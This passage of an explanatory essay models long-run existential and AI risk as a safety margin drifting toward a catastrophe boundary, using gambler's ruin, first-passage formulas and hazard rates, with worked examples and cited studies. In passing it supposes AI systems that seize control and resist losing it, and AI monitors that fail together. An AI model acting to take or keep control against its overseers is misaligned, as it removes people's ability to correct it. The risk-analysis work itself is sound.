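- Irreversible collapse, in which people may survive but can never again preserve or rebuild a viable civilisation.
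- Permanent disempowerment, in which people lose meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term course and any realistic way of regaining it, even if they remain alive and prosperous.

Extinction is absorbing without further argument, but the other two are absorbing only because their definitions include permanence. This is a problem in practice because observers can see that a civilisation has collapsed or that AI systems run its institutions, but whether the loss is permanent depends on the future. Kulveit and colleagues use a weaker and more realistic standard, an "effectively irreversible" loss of influence. The modeller should place zero at the point where recovery stops being realistic, which may lie well below the point where a disaster becomes obvious.

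If society can recover from a collapse at zero, the probability of hitting zero overstates the risk of permanent catastrophe. Suppose that in the running example half of all collapses are permanent, and that after the others society recovers and faces the same drift and volatility. If every recovery restores the margin to 1, the risk of permanent catastrophe falls from about 20 percent to about 11 percent. If recovery restores it only to 0.2, the risk is about 16 percent, because a second collapse is then likely.

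*Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis, 2026) simulates a boundary of this kind in ten scenarios for the next thousand years. In each, a civilisation draws down a stock of resources at a constant rate. It collapses when the stock reaches zero or when a random disaster strikes, lies dormant for some decades, and then resumes with part of its original stock, so it never goes extinct.

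In the "Living with the Land" scenario, the stock starts at 600 units and falls by 2.5 a year, so the first collapse comes after 240 years. The civilisation lies dormant for a century, then recovers only a tenth of its original stock, which lasts 24 years before the next collapse. As this cycle of dormancy and partial recovery repeats, the civilisation is active for about 38 percent of the millennium, the lowest share in any of the ten scenarios. In two scenarios with no depletion and no random disasters, it stays active throughout.

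Across the scenarios, the depletion rate and the fraction of resources recovered after a collapse influenced the results most consistently. In a boundary model, these are the drift and the restarting margin. Blanco and colleagues derived most of their parameters from the scenarios' narratives rather than from data, so the finding illustrates how such a model behaves and is not a forecast.

Recovery may also become harder after each collapse. The Effective Altruism Forum post *Modelling civilisation beyond a catastrophe* uses Markov chains to model a civilisation that can fall back to pre-industrial life, rebuild and collapse again. In one version, the odds of lasting success fall with every collapse because earlier civilisations have used up accessible fossil fuels, phosphorus and other resources. The post concludes that the right measure is the probability that civilisation ever reaches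 a secure state, not the chance of a single recovery.

The same approach can estimate the harm from setbacks far short of collapse. If the annual risk of a civilisation-wrecking catastrophe is 0.2 percent, an economic depression that delays progress by ten years adds about 2 percentage points of risk. If such a catastrophe lowers the chance of eventual success by a fifth, the depression reduces the expected long-term value by about 0.4 percent. The post presents these only as toy numbers, but the reasoning also applies to a boundary model, where a setback does harm by keeping the margin low for longer.

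### A safe boundary on the other side

A secure state would be a second, upper absorbing boundary. In *Modelling civilisation beyond a catastrophe*, civilisation reaches it by founding self-sustaining colonies in at least two star systems. The post includes exceptions, such as a hostile AI that could follow people to other stars. For AI risk, a more natural upper boundary might be a method of control that keeps working however capable AI systems become.

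Without this boundary, a model allows permanent survival only if its drift is positive. The gambler with £1 and a fair coin is certain to go broke by playing forever, but has a one in five chance of reaching £5 first and can keep the money by stopping there. Anyone who thinks AI progress is steadily eroding the safety margin but still expects humanity to survive is in effect assuming that society can reach a state where the danger ends.

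That assumption needs separate justification. Growiec and Prettner object that an AI system may be safe when it takes over and become dangerous later, so a process that appears to have reached safety might not stay there. The 100 percent maximum on the human share of control is not a safe boundary, because people held nearly all the control before AI existed and can lose it from that level.

### Why p(doom) is not the margin

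Many people who follow AI state a *p(doom)*, their probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. Because this is a forecast of the danger rather than the danger itself, 1 − p is not the safety margin, and changes in forecasts do not measure that margin's drift and volatility.

A rational forecast has no predictable drift. A forecaster who says 30 percent today but expects to say 40 percent next year already has reason to say 40 percent. New evidence will move the forecast, but the possible rises and falls, weighted by their probabilities, must cancel out. Mathematicians call a process with this property a *martingale*.

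Once the outcome is certain, the forecast is either 0 or 1. Its expected final value must equal its present value, so a forecast of 0.3 ends at 1 with probability 0.3. Greater volatility can make the forecast reach 0 or 1 sooner, but it doesn't change that probability. If the quantity that moves is instead the true safety margin, and its drift is positive, greater volatility raises the lifetime risk.

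Treating 1 − p as the margin can therefore produce absurd results. With zero drift and only a lower boundary, catastrophe is certain in the model whatever the forecast. The model also implies that making the forecast less volatile would help, but a government could do that by suppressing news about AI, without making anyone safer.

In a boundary model, p(doom) is an output. In the running example, a forecaster who could observe the margin and knew its drift and volatility would raise p(doom) when the margin fell and lower it when the margin rose. The margin rises on average, but the forecast does not drift, because it already accounts for that expected rise.

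Although a rational forecast cannot have a predictable direction, the total size of its movements is predictable in one respect. Write Δ for each change in the forecast. Because each update averages zero given everything known before it, the products of different updates also average zero, and only the squares remain:

E[ΣΔ²] = E[(final value − p)²] = p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p).

At p = 0.3, the expected sum of squared updates is 0.21.

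The AI researcher Thomas Kwa used this fact to argue that people should change their p(doom) by a percentage point surprisingly often. If a forecast starts at 50 percent and moves up or down by one point at a time, the sum is 0.25 and each update contributes 0.0001, so it takes 2,500 updates on average to reach certainty. Spread evenly over ten years, that is between four and five a week. From 30 percent, the average is 2,100 updates, or about four a week. Kwa expected fewer in practice because a few large updates would account for much of the total. Even so, Kwa thought an ideal market price would move by a point in perhaps half of all weeks. Kwa later clarified that this described how a well-calibrated forecast would tend to look, and was not advice to update more often.

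Several replies challenged the step from the total to the number of updates. The average can mislead, since a forecast of 1 percent that moves in one-point steps needs 99 updates on average but has an even chance of reaching zero on the first. Larger steps also reduce the number quickly, so a forecast that starts at 50 percent and moves in ten-point steps would need only 25 updates on average. Another critic objected that rational beliefs need not follow a random walk, because the martingale property barely constrains the sizes of the updates. This objection is correct and limits Kwa's conclusion, but the formula for the sum of squares still holds because it does not depend on those sizes.

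One counterexample spreads a 50 percent chance of catastrophe evenly over the next ten years, with no risk afterwards and no warning signs. Each quiet week then lowers the forecast by less than 0.2 percentage points, and only the catastrophe can move it by more than one percentage point. The expected sum of squared changes in the forecast is still 0.25, but the jump when catastrophe happens accounts for nearly all of it. If catastrophe arrives at a rate like this, a forecaster would have almost nothing to update on until it happened, whereas one who could watch a diffusing safety margin would see the risk change in many small steps.

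## Calculating the chance of ever hitting the boundary

The running example's lifetime risk of about 20 percent comes from the gambler's-ruin formula in the limit of very small steps. The formula and its limit are standard theorems, not published findings about AI.

### The gambler's chance of ruin

A gambler has £n and bets £1 on each toss of a coin, winning with probability p and losing with probability q = 1 − p. The opponent has £(m − n), so the game stops when the gambler has either nothing or all £m. Let rₙ be the gambler's chance of ending with nothing.

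After one toss the gambler has £(n + 1) or £(n − 1). The coin has no memory, so the chance of ruin is then the same as if the game had started with that sum. This gives the recurrence

rₙ = p·rₙ₊₁ + q·rₙ₋₁, with r₀ = 1 and rₘ = 0.

Sigman (2009), in *Gambler's Ruin Problem*, solves the matching recurrence for the chance of winning by comparing neighbouring values. The same method works here. Because p + q = 1, the left side equals p·rₙ + q·rₙ, and rearranging gives

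rₙ − rₙ₊₁ = (q/p)(rₙ₋₁ − rₙ).

Each extra pound therefore lowers the chance of ruin by q/p times as much as the pound before it. Write ρ for q/p. The reductions from successive pounds are in the proportions 1, ρ, ρ², and so on up to ρᵐ⁻¹. Together they must add up to 1, because the risk falls from 1 when the gambler has nothing to 0 when the gambler has everything. The risk at £n is the share of the total reduction that the remaining pounds would bring:

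rₙ = (ρⁿ + … + ρᵐ⁻¹)/(1 + ρ + … + ρᵐ⁻¹) = (ρⁿ − ρᵐ)/(1 − ρᵐ).

The lecture notes *Gambler's ruin* give the same formula. For a fair coin, each extra pound lowers the risk by the same amount, so rₙ = 1 − n/m.

A casino has far more money than any of its customers, so let the opponent's bankroll grow without limit. There are three cases:

- If p is above one half, ρ is below 1 and ρᵐ shrinks to nothing. The chance of ruin is (q/p)ⁿ.
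- If p is exactly one half, n/m shrinks to nothing and ruin is certain. Naheem's gambler with £1 goes broke with probability 99 percent against an opponent with £99, and 99.9 percent against one with £999.
- If p is below one half, ρᵐ grows until it dominates both the top and the bottom of the fraction, and ruin is again certain.

Sigman applies the result to an insurer that earns $1 a day but on some days pays a $2 claim, for a net loss of $1. If 51 percent of days have no claim, the chance of eventual ruin is 67 percent with a reserve of $10 and 1.8 percent with a reserve of $100. If only half the days have no claim, eventual ruin is certain whatever the reserve.

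The chance of ruin is an nth power because the gambler has to lose the money one pound at a time. Someone with £3 must fall to £2, then to £1, then to nothing, and each fall has the same probability. The argument fails if a single loss can exceed £1, so sudden catastrophes need separate treatment.

### From coin tosses to a diffusion

In the running example, the margin starts at 1, which is ten steps of 0.1 above zero. A random walk with steps of that size reproduces the drift and volatility if each step has a 54 percent chance of going up. The chance that the walk ever reaches zero is (0.46/0.54)¹⁰, or 20.1 percent. With steps of 0.01, the margin starts a hundred steps above zero and each step has a 50.4 percent chance of going up. The chance of ever reaching zero is then (0.496/0.504)¹⁰⁰, or 20.2 percent.

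The general case works the same way. If the margin moves every Δ years, each step must have size σ√Δ to add a variance of σ² a year. The coin must land "up" with probability ½(1 + μ√Δ/σ) to produce the drift. For small Δ, the ratio q/p is then very close to exp(−2μ√Δ/σ). A margin of x is x/(σ√Δ) steps from zero, so we raise the ratio to that power. The √Δ cancels, which leaves

lifetime risk = exp(−2μx/σ²) if μ is positive, and 1 if μ is zero or negative.

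*Conditioned diffusion processes with an absorbing boundary condition* (2022) gives the same result for a boundary above the starting point, where upward drift is dangerous. In the running example, 2 × 0.05 × 1/0.0625 = 1.6, so the chance of ever hitting the boundary is e^(−1.6), or 20.2 percent.

Each extra unit of starting margin divides the risk by the same factor. A margin of 0.5 gives a lifetime risk of 44.9 percent, and a margin of 2 gives 4.1 percent. Reducing the risk to 1 percent would take a margin of about 2.9.

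For a given margin, the lifetime risk depends only on the drift-to-variance ratio μ/σ², which is 0.8 in the running example. If the drift and the variance both doubled, the lifetime risk would stay at 20.2 percent, but the process would run twice as fast.

The formula also shows that whether a drift close to zero is slightly positive or slightly negative makes little difference to the lifetime risk. A drift of 0.01 gives a risk of 73 percent, and a drift of 0.001 gives 97 percent.

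All these figures assume that catastrophe is irreversible once the margin touches zero. *Ruin probability with Parisian delay for a spectrally negative Lévy risk process* (2010) relaxes that assumption for insurers by using "Parisian" ruin, in which an insurer fails only if its reserves stay below zero for longer than a fixed grace period. For the running example, the paper's formula gives a lifetime risk of 12.2 percent with a grace period of one year and 6.5 percent with five years.

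The lower figure depends on two assumptions, that people would have a year to reverse a loss of control over AI and that the margin would still tend to rise after falling below zero. The second assumption is doubtful if AI systems that have gained control resist losing it.

### The risk by a given date

The chance that the margin reaches zero within T years is

P(by T) = Φ((−x − μT)/(σ√T)) + exp(−2μx/σ²) · Φ((−x + μT)/(σ√T)),

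where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. *Ruin probability with Parisian delay* includes this formula as well.

To see where the two terms come from, suppose the margin could fall below zero and keep moving. After T years it would be normally distributed with mean x + μT and standard deviation σ√T. The first term is the chance that it would then be below zero. Any path that ends below zero must have crossed zero on the way, so it counts as a catastrophe.

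The second term covers paths that touch zero but would have been back above it by year T. We can calculate their probability using the coin again. A path that takes a gambler from £n to £0 has n more losses than wins, so if it has k wins, its probability is pᵏqⁿ⁺ᵏ. With a mirror-image coin, which wins with probability q, the same path has probability qᵏpⁿ⁺ᵏ. The path is therefore (q/p)ⁿ times as likely with the original coin as with the mirror-image coin, however long it is. In the diffusion, this factor becomes exp(−2μx/σ²), and the mirror-image coin corresponds to a margin with drift −μ.

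Once a path has touched zero, a margin with drift μ is as likely to end above zero as one with drift −μ is to end below it. The second Φ in the formula is the probability that a margin with drift −μ ends below zero. Multiplying it by exp(−2μx/σ²) therefore gives the probability that a margin with drift μ touches zero and ends above it.

The mirror image also gives a check on the arithmetic. If the running example's drift were −0.05 instead of 0.05, the ten-year risk would be 40.7 percent. Multiplying this by 0.202 gives 8.2 percent, the ten-year risk with the original drift. The margin is certain to reach zero eventually if the drift is negative, so the same multiplication gives the original lifetime risk of 20.2 percent.

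For the running example, the two terms work out as follows:

- Within 10 years, the first term is Φ(−1.90) = 2.9 percent. The second is 0.202 × Φ(−0.63) = 5.3 percent. The total is 8.2 percent.
- Within 100 years, the first term is Φ(−2.40) = 0.8 percent. The second is 0.202 × Φ(1.60) = 19.1 percent. The total is 19.9 percent.
- As T grows without limit, the first term falls to zero and the second rises to 20.2 percent.

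Nearly two thirds of the ten-year risk comes from paths that hit the boundary but would have recovered by the end of the decade. Checking the margin only in year ten would put the risk at 2.9 percent instead of 8.2 percent. Merton's original model of default omits the same kind of path because it tests for default only on the day the debt falls due.

The table compares the running example with two other models that give the same ten-year risk. One has a constant hazard of 0.0086 a year. The other is a boundary model with the same starting margin, no drift and a volatility of about 0.18.

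| Model | Within 10 years | Within 100 years | Within 1,000 years | Ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary, drift 0.05 | 8.2% | 19.9% | 20.2% | 20.2% |
| Boundary, no drift | 8.2% | 58.2% | 86.2% | 100% |
| Constant hazard | 8.2% | 57.5% | 99.98% | 100% |

If the running example were true, assuming a constant hazard would overstate the risk over a century almost threefold. The difference comes from the drift, because without it the boundary model gives nearly the same risk over that period as the constant hazard does.

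### Whether repeated risks make ruin certain

A common warning based on gambler's ruin is that anyone who keeps taking small risks of ruin will eventually be ruined. In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) argue that someone who survives a tiny "one-off" risk of ruin and then keeps taking others like it will "eventually go bust with probability 1". They conclude that policymakers must treat any genuine risk of total ruin as if it were inevitable.

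If every exposure carries the same nonzero chance of ruin, the probability of eventual ruin approaches 100 percent as exposures accumulate. Taleb and colleagues use the example of a one in ten thousand chance per exposure. At that rate, ruin is more likely than not after about 6,900 exposures and 99 percent likely after about 46,000.

Rozendal (2020), in *The problem of collective ruin*, applies gambler's ruin to many separate decision-makers, each of whom may accept a low risk of existential catastrophe for a local benefit. If a hundred organisations each take a 0.1 percent risk every year, the combined risk is 9.5 percent in the first year and 99.3 percent over 50 years, although no single decision looks reckless. Rozendal advises avoiding actions that could increase existential risk unless they have obvious benefits that outweigh it, which is milder than the advice of Taleb and colleagues.

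However, ruin is not certain if the cumulative hazard stays finite. *Survival Strategies* (2008) measures cumulative hazard in "years at risk", the number of years at the initial risk that would be as dangerous as the entire future. If each year's hazard is 60 percent of the previous year's, the total is 1/(1 − 0.6), or 2.5 years at risk. With a 1 percent risk in the first year, the chance of surviving forever is 97.5 percent.

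Sandberg and Armstrong (2012), in *Indefinite survival through backup copies*, show that an entity can have a nonzero chance of surviving for ever by slowly adding copies of itself. The entity keeps the copies in separate places and replaces any that are lost. If each copy has an independent 10 percent chance of destruction per year, the chance of losing all N copies in the same year is 0.1ᴺ. For any fixed N, this will happen eventually. But if the entity starts with one copy and adds another each year, it has an 89 percent chance of surviving for ever. To keep that chance above zero, the number of copies only has to grow with the logarithm of time, and nine copies could be enough after a million years.

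The weak point is the assumption that copies fail independently. Sandberg and Armstrong expect common-mode risks, which affect all copies identically, to dominate in practice. If such a risk never falls towards zero, surviving for ever is impossible. The same objection applies to layers of AI safeguards, because ten monitoring systems built on the same AI model may share a flaw and all fail at once.

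In a boundary model, a growing safety margin has the same effect as extra copies. If the margin in the running example grew from 1 to 5, the remaining lifetime risk would fall from 20.2 percent to 0.03 percent.

The world can have some chance of surviving forever even if growth in the average margin slows over time. Fluctuations grow with the square root of time, so the average margin has to grow faster than that. If volatility is constant, growth in proportion to t^0.6 is enough, but with growth in proportion to t^0.4 catastrophe is certain, even though the average margin still grows without limit.

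Growth helps only if it increases the margin by more than it increases the danger. In Growiec and Prettner's scenario of mounting side effects, where the hazard rises with the logarithm of consumption, faster economic growth shortens humanity's expected lifespan.

A gambler can also cancel out the benefit of a growing bankroll by raising the stakes. Suppose the gambler wins each toss with probability p = 0.6, raises the stake to a tenth of the bankroll after each win, and never lowers it after a loss. The stake is always at least a tenth of the bankroll, so ten losses in a row are enough for ruin. Any ten tosses have about a 1 in 9,500 chance of all being losses, so the gambler is certain to go broke eventually despite the favourable odds. A society that relaxed its precautions whenever AI seemed safer, and never tightened them after a setback, would be in a similar position.

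Taleb and colleagues also argue that ruin does infinite harm because it lasts forever, so weighing harms against benefits makes no sense. This fits poorly with their claim that ruin is certain. If every period carries the same chance of ruin, the expected length of the future is finite, as in the Simple Model. If the value of each period is also bounded, the loss from an early end is finite too.

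The slogan is therefore a good warning against taking the same risk over and over. Whether it applies to AI depends on whether later systems are as dangerous as earlier ones, given the safeguards in place by then, and we cannot determine that from the gambler's-ruin theorem.

### When shocks grow with the margin

So far, volatility has been the same whatever the size of the margin. In many settings, shocks are proportional instead. A financial crisis takes away a percentage of people's wealth, not a fixed sum. If the margin M behaves like this, it follows *geometric Brownian motion*,

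dM = mM dt + σM dW,

where m is the average growth rate and σ is now the volatility of percentage changes.

Proportional shocks reduce long-run growth even when gains and losses are equally large. A margin that gains 25 percent one year and loses 25 percent the next ends at 1.25 × 0.75 ≈ 0.94 of its original size, a loss of about 3 percent a year. A proportional change of s changes the logarithm of M by about s − s²/2. Over a short time dt, the average of s is m dt and the average of s² is σ² dt, so the logarithm has a drift of m − σ²/2.

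The logarithm of M is an ordinary diffusion with constant drift and volatility, so the lifetime formula applies to it. A geometric process never reaches zero exactly, so the modeller has to place the boundary at some critical level L above zero. The distance to the boundary is then x = ln(M₀/L), where M₀ is the starting margin. This gives

lifetime risk = (L/M₀)^(2m/σ² − 1) if m is greater than σ²/2, and 1 otherwise.

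Suppose M starts at 2.72 times the critical level, so that x = 1, and the volatility is again 0.25. The correction σ²/2 is then about 3.1 percentage points a year. If the logarithm of M has a drift of 0.05, the lifetime risk is 20.2 percent, as before. But if 5 percent is the average growth rate of M, the logarithm has a drift of only 0.019 and the lifetime risk is 55 percent. Someone who estimates that safety is "growing by 5 percent a year" therefore has to specify whether the figure is the drift of the logarithm or the average growth rate of M.

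At an average growth rate of 3 percent, catastrophe is certain. Without the boundary, the median margin after a century would be 12 percent below its starting size. The average would be 20 times the starting size, but only because a few paths grow very large.

Conservation biologists have also found that a population can grow on average and still be at risk of dying out. *Life-history strategy and extinction risk in the warm desert perennial spring ephemeral* models a rare desert plant whose numbers grow by about 9 percent a year on average. But good and bad years differ so much that the population has a 47 percent chance of falling below 200 plants, the paper's threshold for near-extinction, within 50 years. The main danger is a run of bad years that stops the plants from replenishing the seeds in the soil.

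Positive growth of the logarithm makes permanent survival possible, but the probability of survival also depends on volatility. With x = 1 and a log drift of 0.05, the lifetime risk is 20 percent at a volatility of 0.25 and 67 percent at a volatility of 0.5. *Geometric-Mean Fitness Does Not Correspond to Long-Term Survival Probability* makes a related point about populations with randomly varying growth rates. In its base model, the population is multiplied each generation by one of two positive numbers, so it can shrink but never reach zero. Other versions allow only whole numbers of individuals, which makes extinction possible.

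The σ²/2 correction does not apply when volatility grows more slowly than the margin. For example, if volatility comes from chance births and deaths among independent individuals, the variance is proportional to the population, not to its square. *Evolution and the duration of a doomed population* uses a diffusion of this kind. Any positive average growth rate then allows some populations to survive forever, although a substantial fraction can still go extinct. A safety margin consisting of many independent safeguards might behave like this, while one exposed to economy-wide shocks would be closer to the geometric case.

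*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) uses first-passage results to model competition between AI companies. In the model, the value of each company's project to build artificial general intelligence follows geometric Brownian motion, and a company deploys its system when that value reaches a threshold. Upward drift increases the danger in this case, because it leads to earlier deployment and leaves less time for safety research.

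Kapelko proposes a regulator that arranges for companies to share computing power and data. Each deal makes their projects more valuable, so they deploy sooner. The regulator therefore charges a fee for the extra danger and spends the money on research into keeping AI systems under control.

To set the fee, Kapelko assumes that the value's average growth rate, μ, exceeds σ²/2, where σ is its volatility, and estimates that a 1 percent rise in value shortens the average wait for deployment by 0.01/μ years. The exact figure is 0.01/(μ − σ²/2) years. If growth is 10 percent a year and volatility is 30 percent, the wait shortens by 1.8 times Kapelko's estimate. Other things equal, the fee would then be too low to cover the danger the deal creates.

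## Working out how the risk is spread over time

The first ten years account for 8.2 percentage points of the running example's 20.2 percent lifetime risk. To find the most dangerous years, we need the *density* of the first-passage time, which is the probability per year that the margin first reaches zero at a given date. Another standard theorem gives this density. The hazard rates below apply it to illustrative numbers and are not published findings about AI.

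### From a density to a hazard rate

Suppose a gambler could go into debt and keep playing. Of all the sequences of t tosses that take the gambler from £n to nothing, a fraction n/t reach nothing for the first time on the last toss. For example, a gambler who starts with £1 has nothing after three tosses if one is a win and two are losses. These can come in three orders, and only with win, loss, loss does the gambler have money left until the third toss.

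The diffusion works in the same way. Take the normal distribution that the margin would have after t years if it could pass through zero, and multiply its height at zero by x/t. This gives the density of the first-passage time:

f(t) = (x/t) · exp(−(x + μt)²/(2σ²t)) / (σ√(2πt)).

Lee and Whitmore (2006), in *Threshold Regression for Survival Analysis*, give this density for drift in either direction. If the drift is towards the boundary, the density is an ordinary probability distribution, the *inverse Gaussian*. If the drift is away from the boundary, the probabilities add up to less than 1 because some paths never reach zero. They call the missing probability a "cure rate", by analogy with patients who are cured. In the running example it is 79.8 percent.

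The hazard rate is the density divided by the probability of having survived so far:

h(t) = f(t)/(1 − P(by t)).

In year 5 of the running example, the density is 1.17 percent a year and the chance of having survived is 96.9 percent, so the hazard rate is 1.21 percent a year. The table compares the running example with two models that differ from it only in their drift.

| Hazard rate, percent a year | Year 1 | Year 5 | Year 10 | Year 20 | Year 50 | Year 100 | Limit |
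|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drift 0.05 (away from the boundary) | 0.02 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0 |
| No drift | 0.05 | 3.1 | 2.9 | 1.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Drift −0.05 (towards the boundary) | 0.12 | 6.8 | 7.0 | 5.6 | 3.9 | 3.1 | 2 |

In each row the hazard rises and then falls, although the drift, the volatility and the boundary never change.

### Drift away from the boundary

The hazard starts near zero because the margin takes time to fall to zero. The running example's margin would have to finish the first year more than four standard deviations below its expected value to end that year at zero. The hazard peaks at about 1.2 percent a year around year 5, then falls to 0.08 percent by year 50.

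The hazard rate falls because the surviving paths are mostly those that have moved away from zero. *Understanding the Shape of the Hazard Rate* (Aalen and Gjessing, 2001) shows that the hazard rate equals σ²/2 times the slope at zero of the margin's probability density among surviving paths, so only survivors very close to the boundary contribute to it. By year 50 few are that close. The average survivor has a margin of 3.9, compared with 3.5 from drift alone, because the average excludes paths that have already hit zero.

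The death rate after a heart attack is a familiar example of a falling hazard, because it is very high at first and then drops sharply. One explanation is that patients differ, and the frailest die first. Aalen and Gjessing offer another that does not require patients to differ, in which every patient starts close to the boundary and either dies soon or moves away from it.

A near miss has the same effect in the running example. If bad luck has cut the margin to 0.2, the hazard rises within three months to the equivalent of 66 percent a year. If the world survives the next five years, the rate falls to about 5 percent, which is still four times the rate in year 5 for a world that starts with a margin of 1.

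### Drift towards the boundary

The hazard can fall over time even when the drift is unfavourable. With a drift of −0.05, for example, catastrophe is certain and takes 20 years on average to occur, but the hazard falls from a peak of about 7.2 percent a year around year 7 to 3.9 percent by year 50.

In the long run the hazard settles at μ²/(2σ²), or 2 percent a year. Drift keeps pushing the surviving paths towards zero, and the boundary keeps removing those that arrive. Eventually the two effects balance, and the distribution of survivors keeps the same shape even as their number shrinks. Aalen and Gjessing call this a *quasistationary distribution*. For drift towards the boundary, its density at a margin of x is

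(μ²/σ⁴) · x · exp(−|μ|x/σ²).

The slope of this curve at zero is μ²/σ⁴, which is 0.64 in the example. Multiplying it by σ²/2 gives the limiting hazard, 2 percent a year. The limiting hazard is proportional to the square of the drift, so doubling the drift towards catastrophe would raise it to 8 percent a year.

The average margin in this distribution is 2.5, although every path started at 1 and the drift has been adverse throughout. A world that had survived for centuries under these conditions would probably have a wider margin than it started with, and the people living in it might wrongly conclude that their safeguards were improving.

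Human mortality may level off in a similar way. *Regularities in human mortality after age 105* found no rapid increase in the risk of death after that age in any of the populations it analysed. But earlier studies had attributed the plateau to inaccurate records, and data on the most recent cohorts were not yet available for most countries. Diffusion models are one of several proposed explanations for such plateaus.

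The limiting hazard does not depend on the starting margin. With a drift of −0.05, starting at 2 instead of 1 cuts the year-5 hazard from 6.8 to 0.2 percent, but the year-50 hazard only from 3.9 to 3.4 percent. Aalen and Gjessing found a similar pattern in 193 patients with throat cancer. Those with less advanced disease had almost no deaths for about a year, and then their death rate gradually caught up with that of the sicker patients. For AI, a one-off improvement in safeguards that left an adverse drift unchanged would lower the hazard at first, but would hardly affect it in worlds that survived long enough.

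Knowing when a catastrophe happened would not reveal the direction of the drift either. At every date, the density for a drift of 0.05 is 20.2 percent of the density for a drift of −0.05. The share of worlds that suffer a catastrophe therefore differs between the two models, but the dates of those catastrophes have the same distribution. In both models, half of the catastrophes come within about 12.5 years.

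The problem extends beyond the sign of the drift. *First-passage time distribution of a Brownian motion* (2023) studies Brownian motion with drift, a diffusion whose drift and volatility are constant. For one sign of the drift, it constructs two other families of diffusions with the same distribution of first-passage times. So even a complete record of when many worlds failed would not show which process had produced the failures.

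If there is no drift, the hazard tends to zero, but too slowly to leave any chance of permanent survival. After t years, when t is large, the hazard is close to 1/(2t) per year, which is about 0.5% a year after a century.

Uncertainty about the drift makes the hazard fall faster. Suppose the drift is equally likely to be 0.05 or −0.05. The combined hazard falls from 3.3 percent a year in year 10 to 0.4 percent in year 50, because most of the worlds with adverse drift have failed by then. Aalen and Gjessing analyse a drift that is normally distributed across individuals. The hazard then falls in proportion to 1/t² in the long run, even if the average drift is towards the boundary. A forecaster's hazard curve may therefore fall because the forecaster is uncertain about the drift, even if the forecaster does not expect any particular world to become safer.

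### A margin that returns to a normal level

Some safety margins may neither grow nor shrink for long. If developers strengthen safeguards after an incident and relax them after a quiet period, the margin keeps returning to a normal level. The standard model of this behaviour is the *Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process*,

dX = a(m − X) dt + σ dW,

where m is the normal level and a is the speed of recovery. The drift is positive when the margin is below m and negative when it is above.

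Without a boundary, the margin would settle into a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation s = σ/√(2a). Survival depends on β = m/s, the number of these standard deviations between the normal level m and catastrophe.

Nobody has found a simple exact formula for the first-passage density of this process, except when the boundary lies at the normal level itself. Martin, Kearney and Craster (2018), in *Long- and short-time asymptotics of the first-passage time*, point out that one published solution is wrong in every other case. When the boundary is far away, however, a good approximation exists. Giorgini, Moon and Wettlaufer (2020), in *Analytical Survival Analysis of the Ornstein-Uhlenbeck Process*, use the constant escape rate

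hazard ≈ a · β · exp(−β²/2)/√(2π).

For comparison, suppose the margin has the running example's volatility of 0.25, a normal level of 1 and a recovery rate of 0.28 a year, so that half of any shortfall disappears in about two and a half years. The standard deviation is one third, which puts catastrophe three standard deviations below the normal level. The formula gives a hazard of 0.37 percent a year. The exact average wait is about 309 years, which corresponds to 0.32 percent a year, so the approximation is slightly too high at this distance.

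The hazard is nearly constant because, as Martin and colleagues explain, the margin's successive positions are almost independent on the timescale of the wait for catastrophe. Each stretch of a few years therefore carries the same small chance of disaster regardless of what came before, just as each minute carries the same chance of decay for a caesium atom that has not yet decayed. They extend this result to a wide class of processes that return to a normal level. It fails for a diffusion with constant drift, which has no normal level to return to.

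This is the case in which the constant-hazard model is a good summary of a boundary model. Because the margin never grows for long, catastrophe is eventually certain in the boundary model, as it is in the constant-hazard model.

A near miss temporarily makes the approximation inaccurate. If the margin falls to 0.17, half a standard deviation above the boundary, it has about a one in three chance of reaching zero before it returns to its normal level. If it does return, the hazard goes back to its usual value.

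Although the hazard barely changes over time, it is very sensitive to volatility. If volatility were 10 percent lower, the boundary would be 3.33 standard deviations away instead of 3. The exponent β²/2 would rise from 4.5 to 5.6, and the hazard would fall from 0.37 to 0.14 percent a year, a factor of about 2.6. The exact average waits give a factor of 2.5. A small error in measuring volatility could therefore cause a large error in the estimated hazard, even if the hazard were known to be constant.

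The effect is larger when the boundary is further away. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) models how courts enforce penalty clauses in contracts for human oversight of AI. In the model, a loss of insurance cover can push the courts into a stricter doctrine, which persists after the cover returns. Random fluctuations would eventually restore the old doctrine, but this takes an average of 10³⁵ periods when the noise, σ, is 0.05 and 10⁴ when it is 0.15. Tripling the noise cuts the exponent to about a ninth because the exponent is proportional to 1/σ². Bauer did not estimate the actual noise, so the model does not determine how long recovery would take.

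The hazard also depends on the speed of recovery. Halving that speed in the example above would raise the standard deviation to 0.47 and more than triple the hazard. If replacing human labour weakened the force that restores the human share of control, that share might stay close to its usual level for years even though an irreversible fall had already become much more likely.

### When the stable state disappears

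A system can also leave a stable state because that state ceases to exist. Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues (2011), in *Tipping points in open systems*, distinguish three mechanisms in their work on sudden climate change:

- Noise-induced tipping, in which random fluctuations push the system out of a stable state that still exists. The escapes described above are of this kind.
- Bifurcation-induced tipping, in which a slowly changing condition passes a critical value and the stable state disappears or becomes unstable.
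- Rate-induced tipping, in which the stable state moves too fast for the system to follow.

The jump to catastrophe in Perrier's model is an example of bifurcation-induced tipping. The state of the system is a single number, which could measure how misaligned the system is. While the random parameter α is below its critical value α_c, the system returns to a stable state near zero after small disturbances. Above α_c, the system no longer stays near that state. The loss is zero before the jump and increases with the size of the jump.

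The paper's main theorem connects the size of the loss to the parameter. For a large loss y,

P(loss > y) = P(α ≥ α_c + η(y)),

where the theorem assumes that the offset η(y) shrinks to zero as y grows. If so, the chance of an extreme loss is almost the same as the chance of crossing the threshold at all. A developer who could identify α and keep it well below α_c would then control both.

The assumption fails in the paper's worked example, a fold bifurcation, where the jump is proportional to the square root of α − α_c. If the loss is proportional to the jump, a loss ten times as large requires overshooting the threshold by a hundred times as much, so η(y) grows instead of shrinking. The chance of crossing is then only an upper limit on the chance of an extreme loss. That limit would still be useful for safety, since making a crossing unlikely would make extreme losses at least as unlikely.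 But whether extreme losses are common would depend on how far α tends to overshoot, which the model takes as given.

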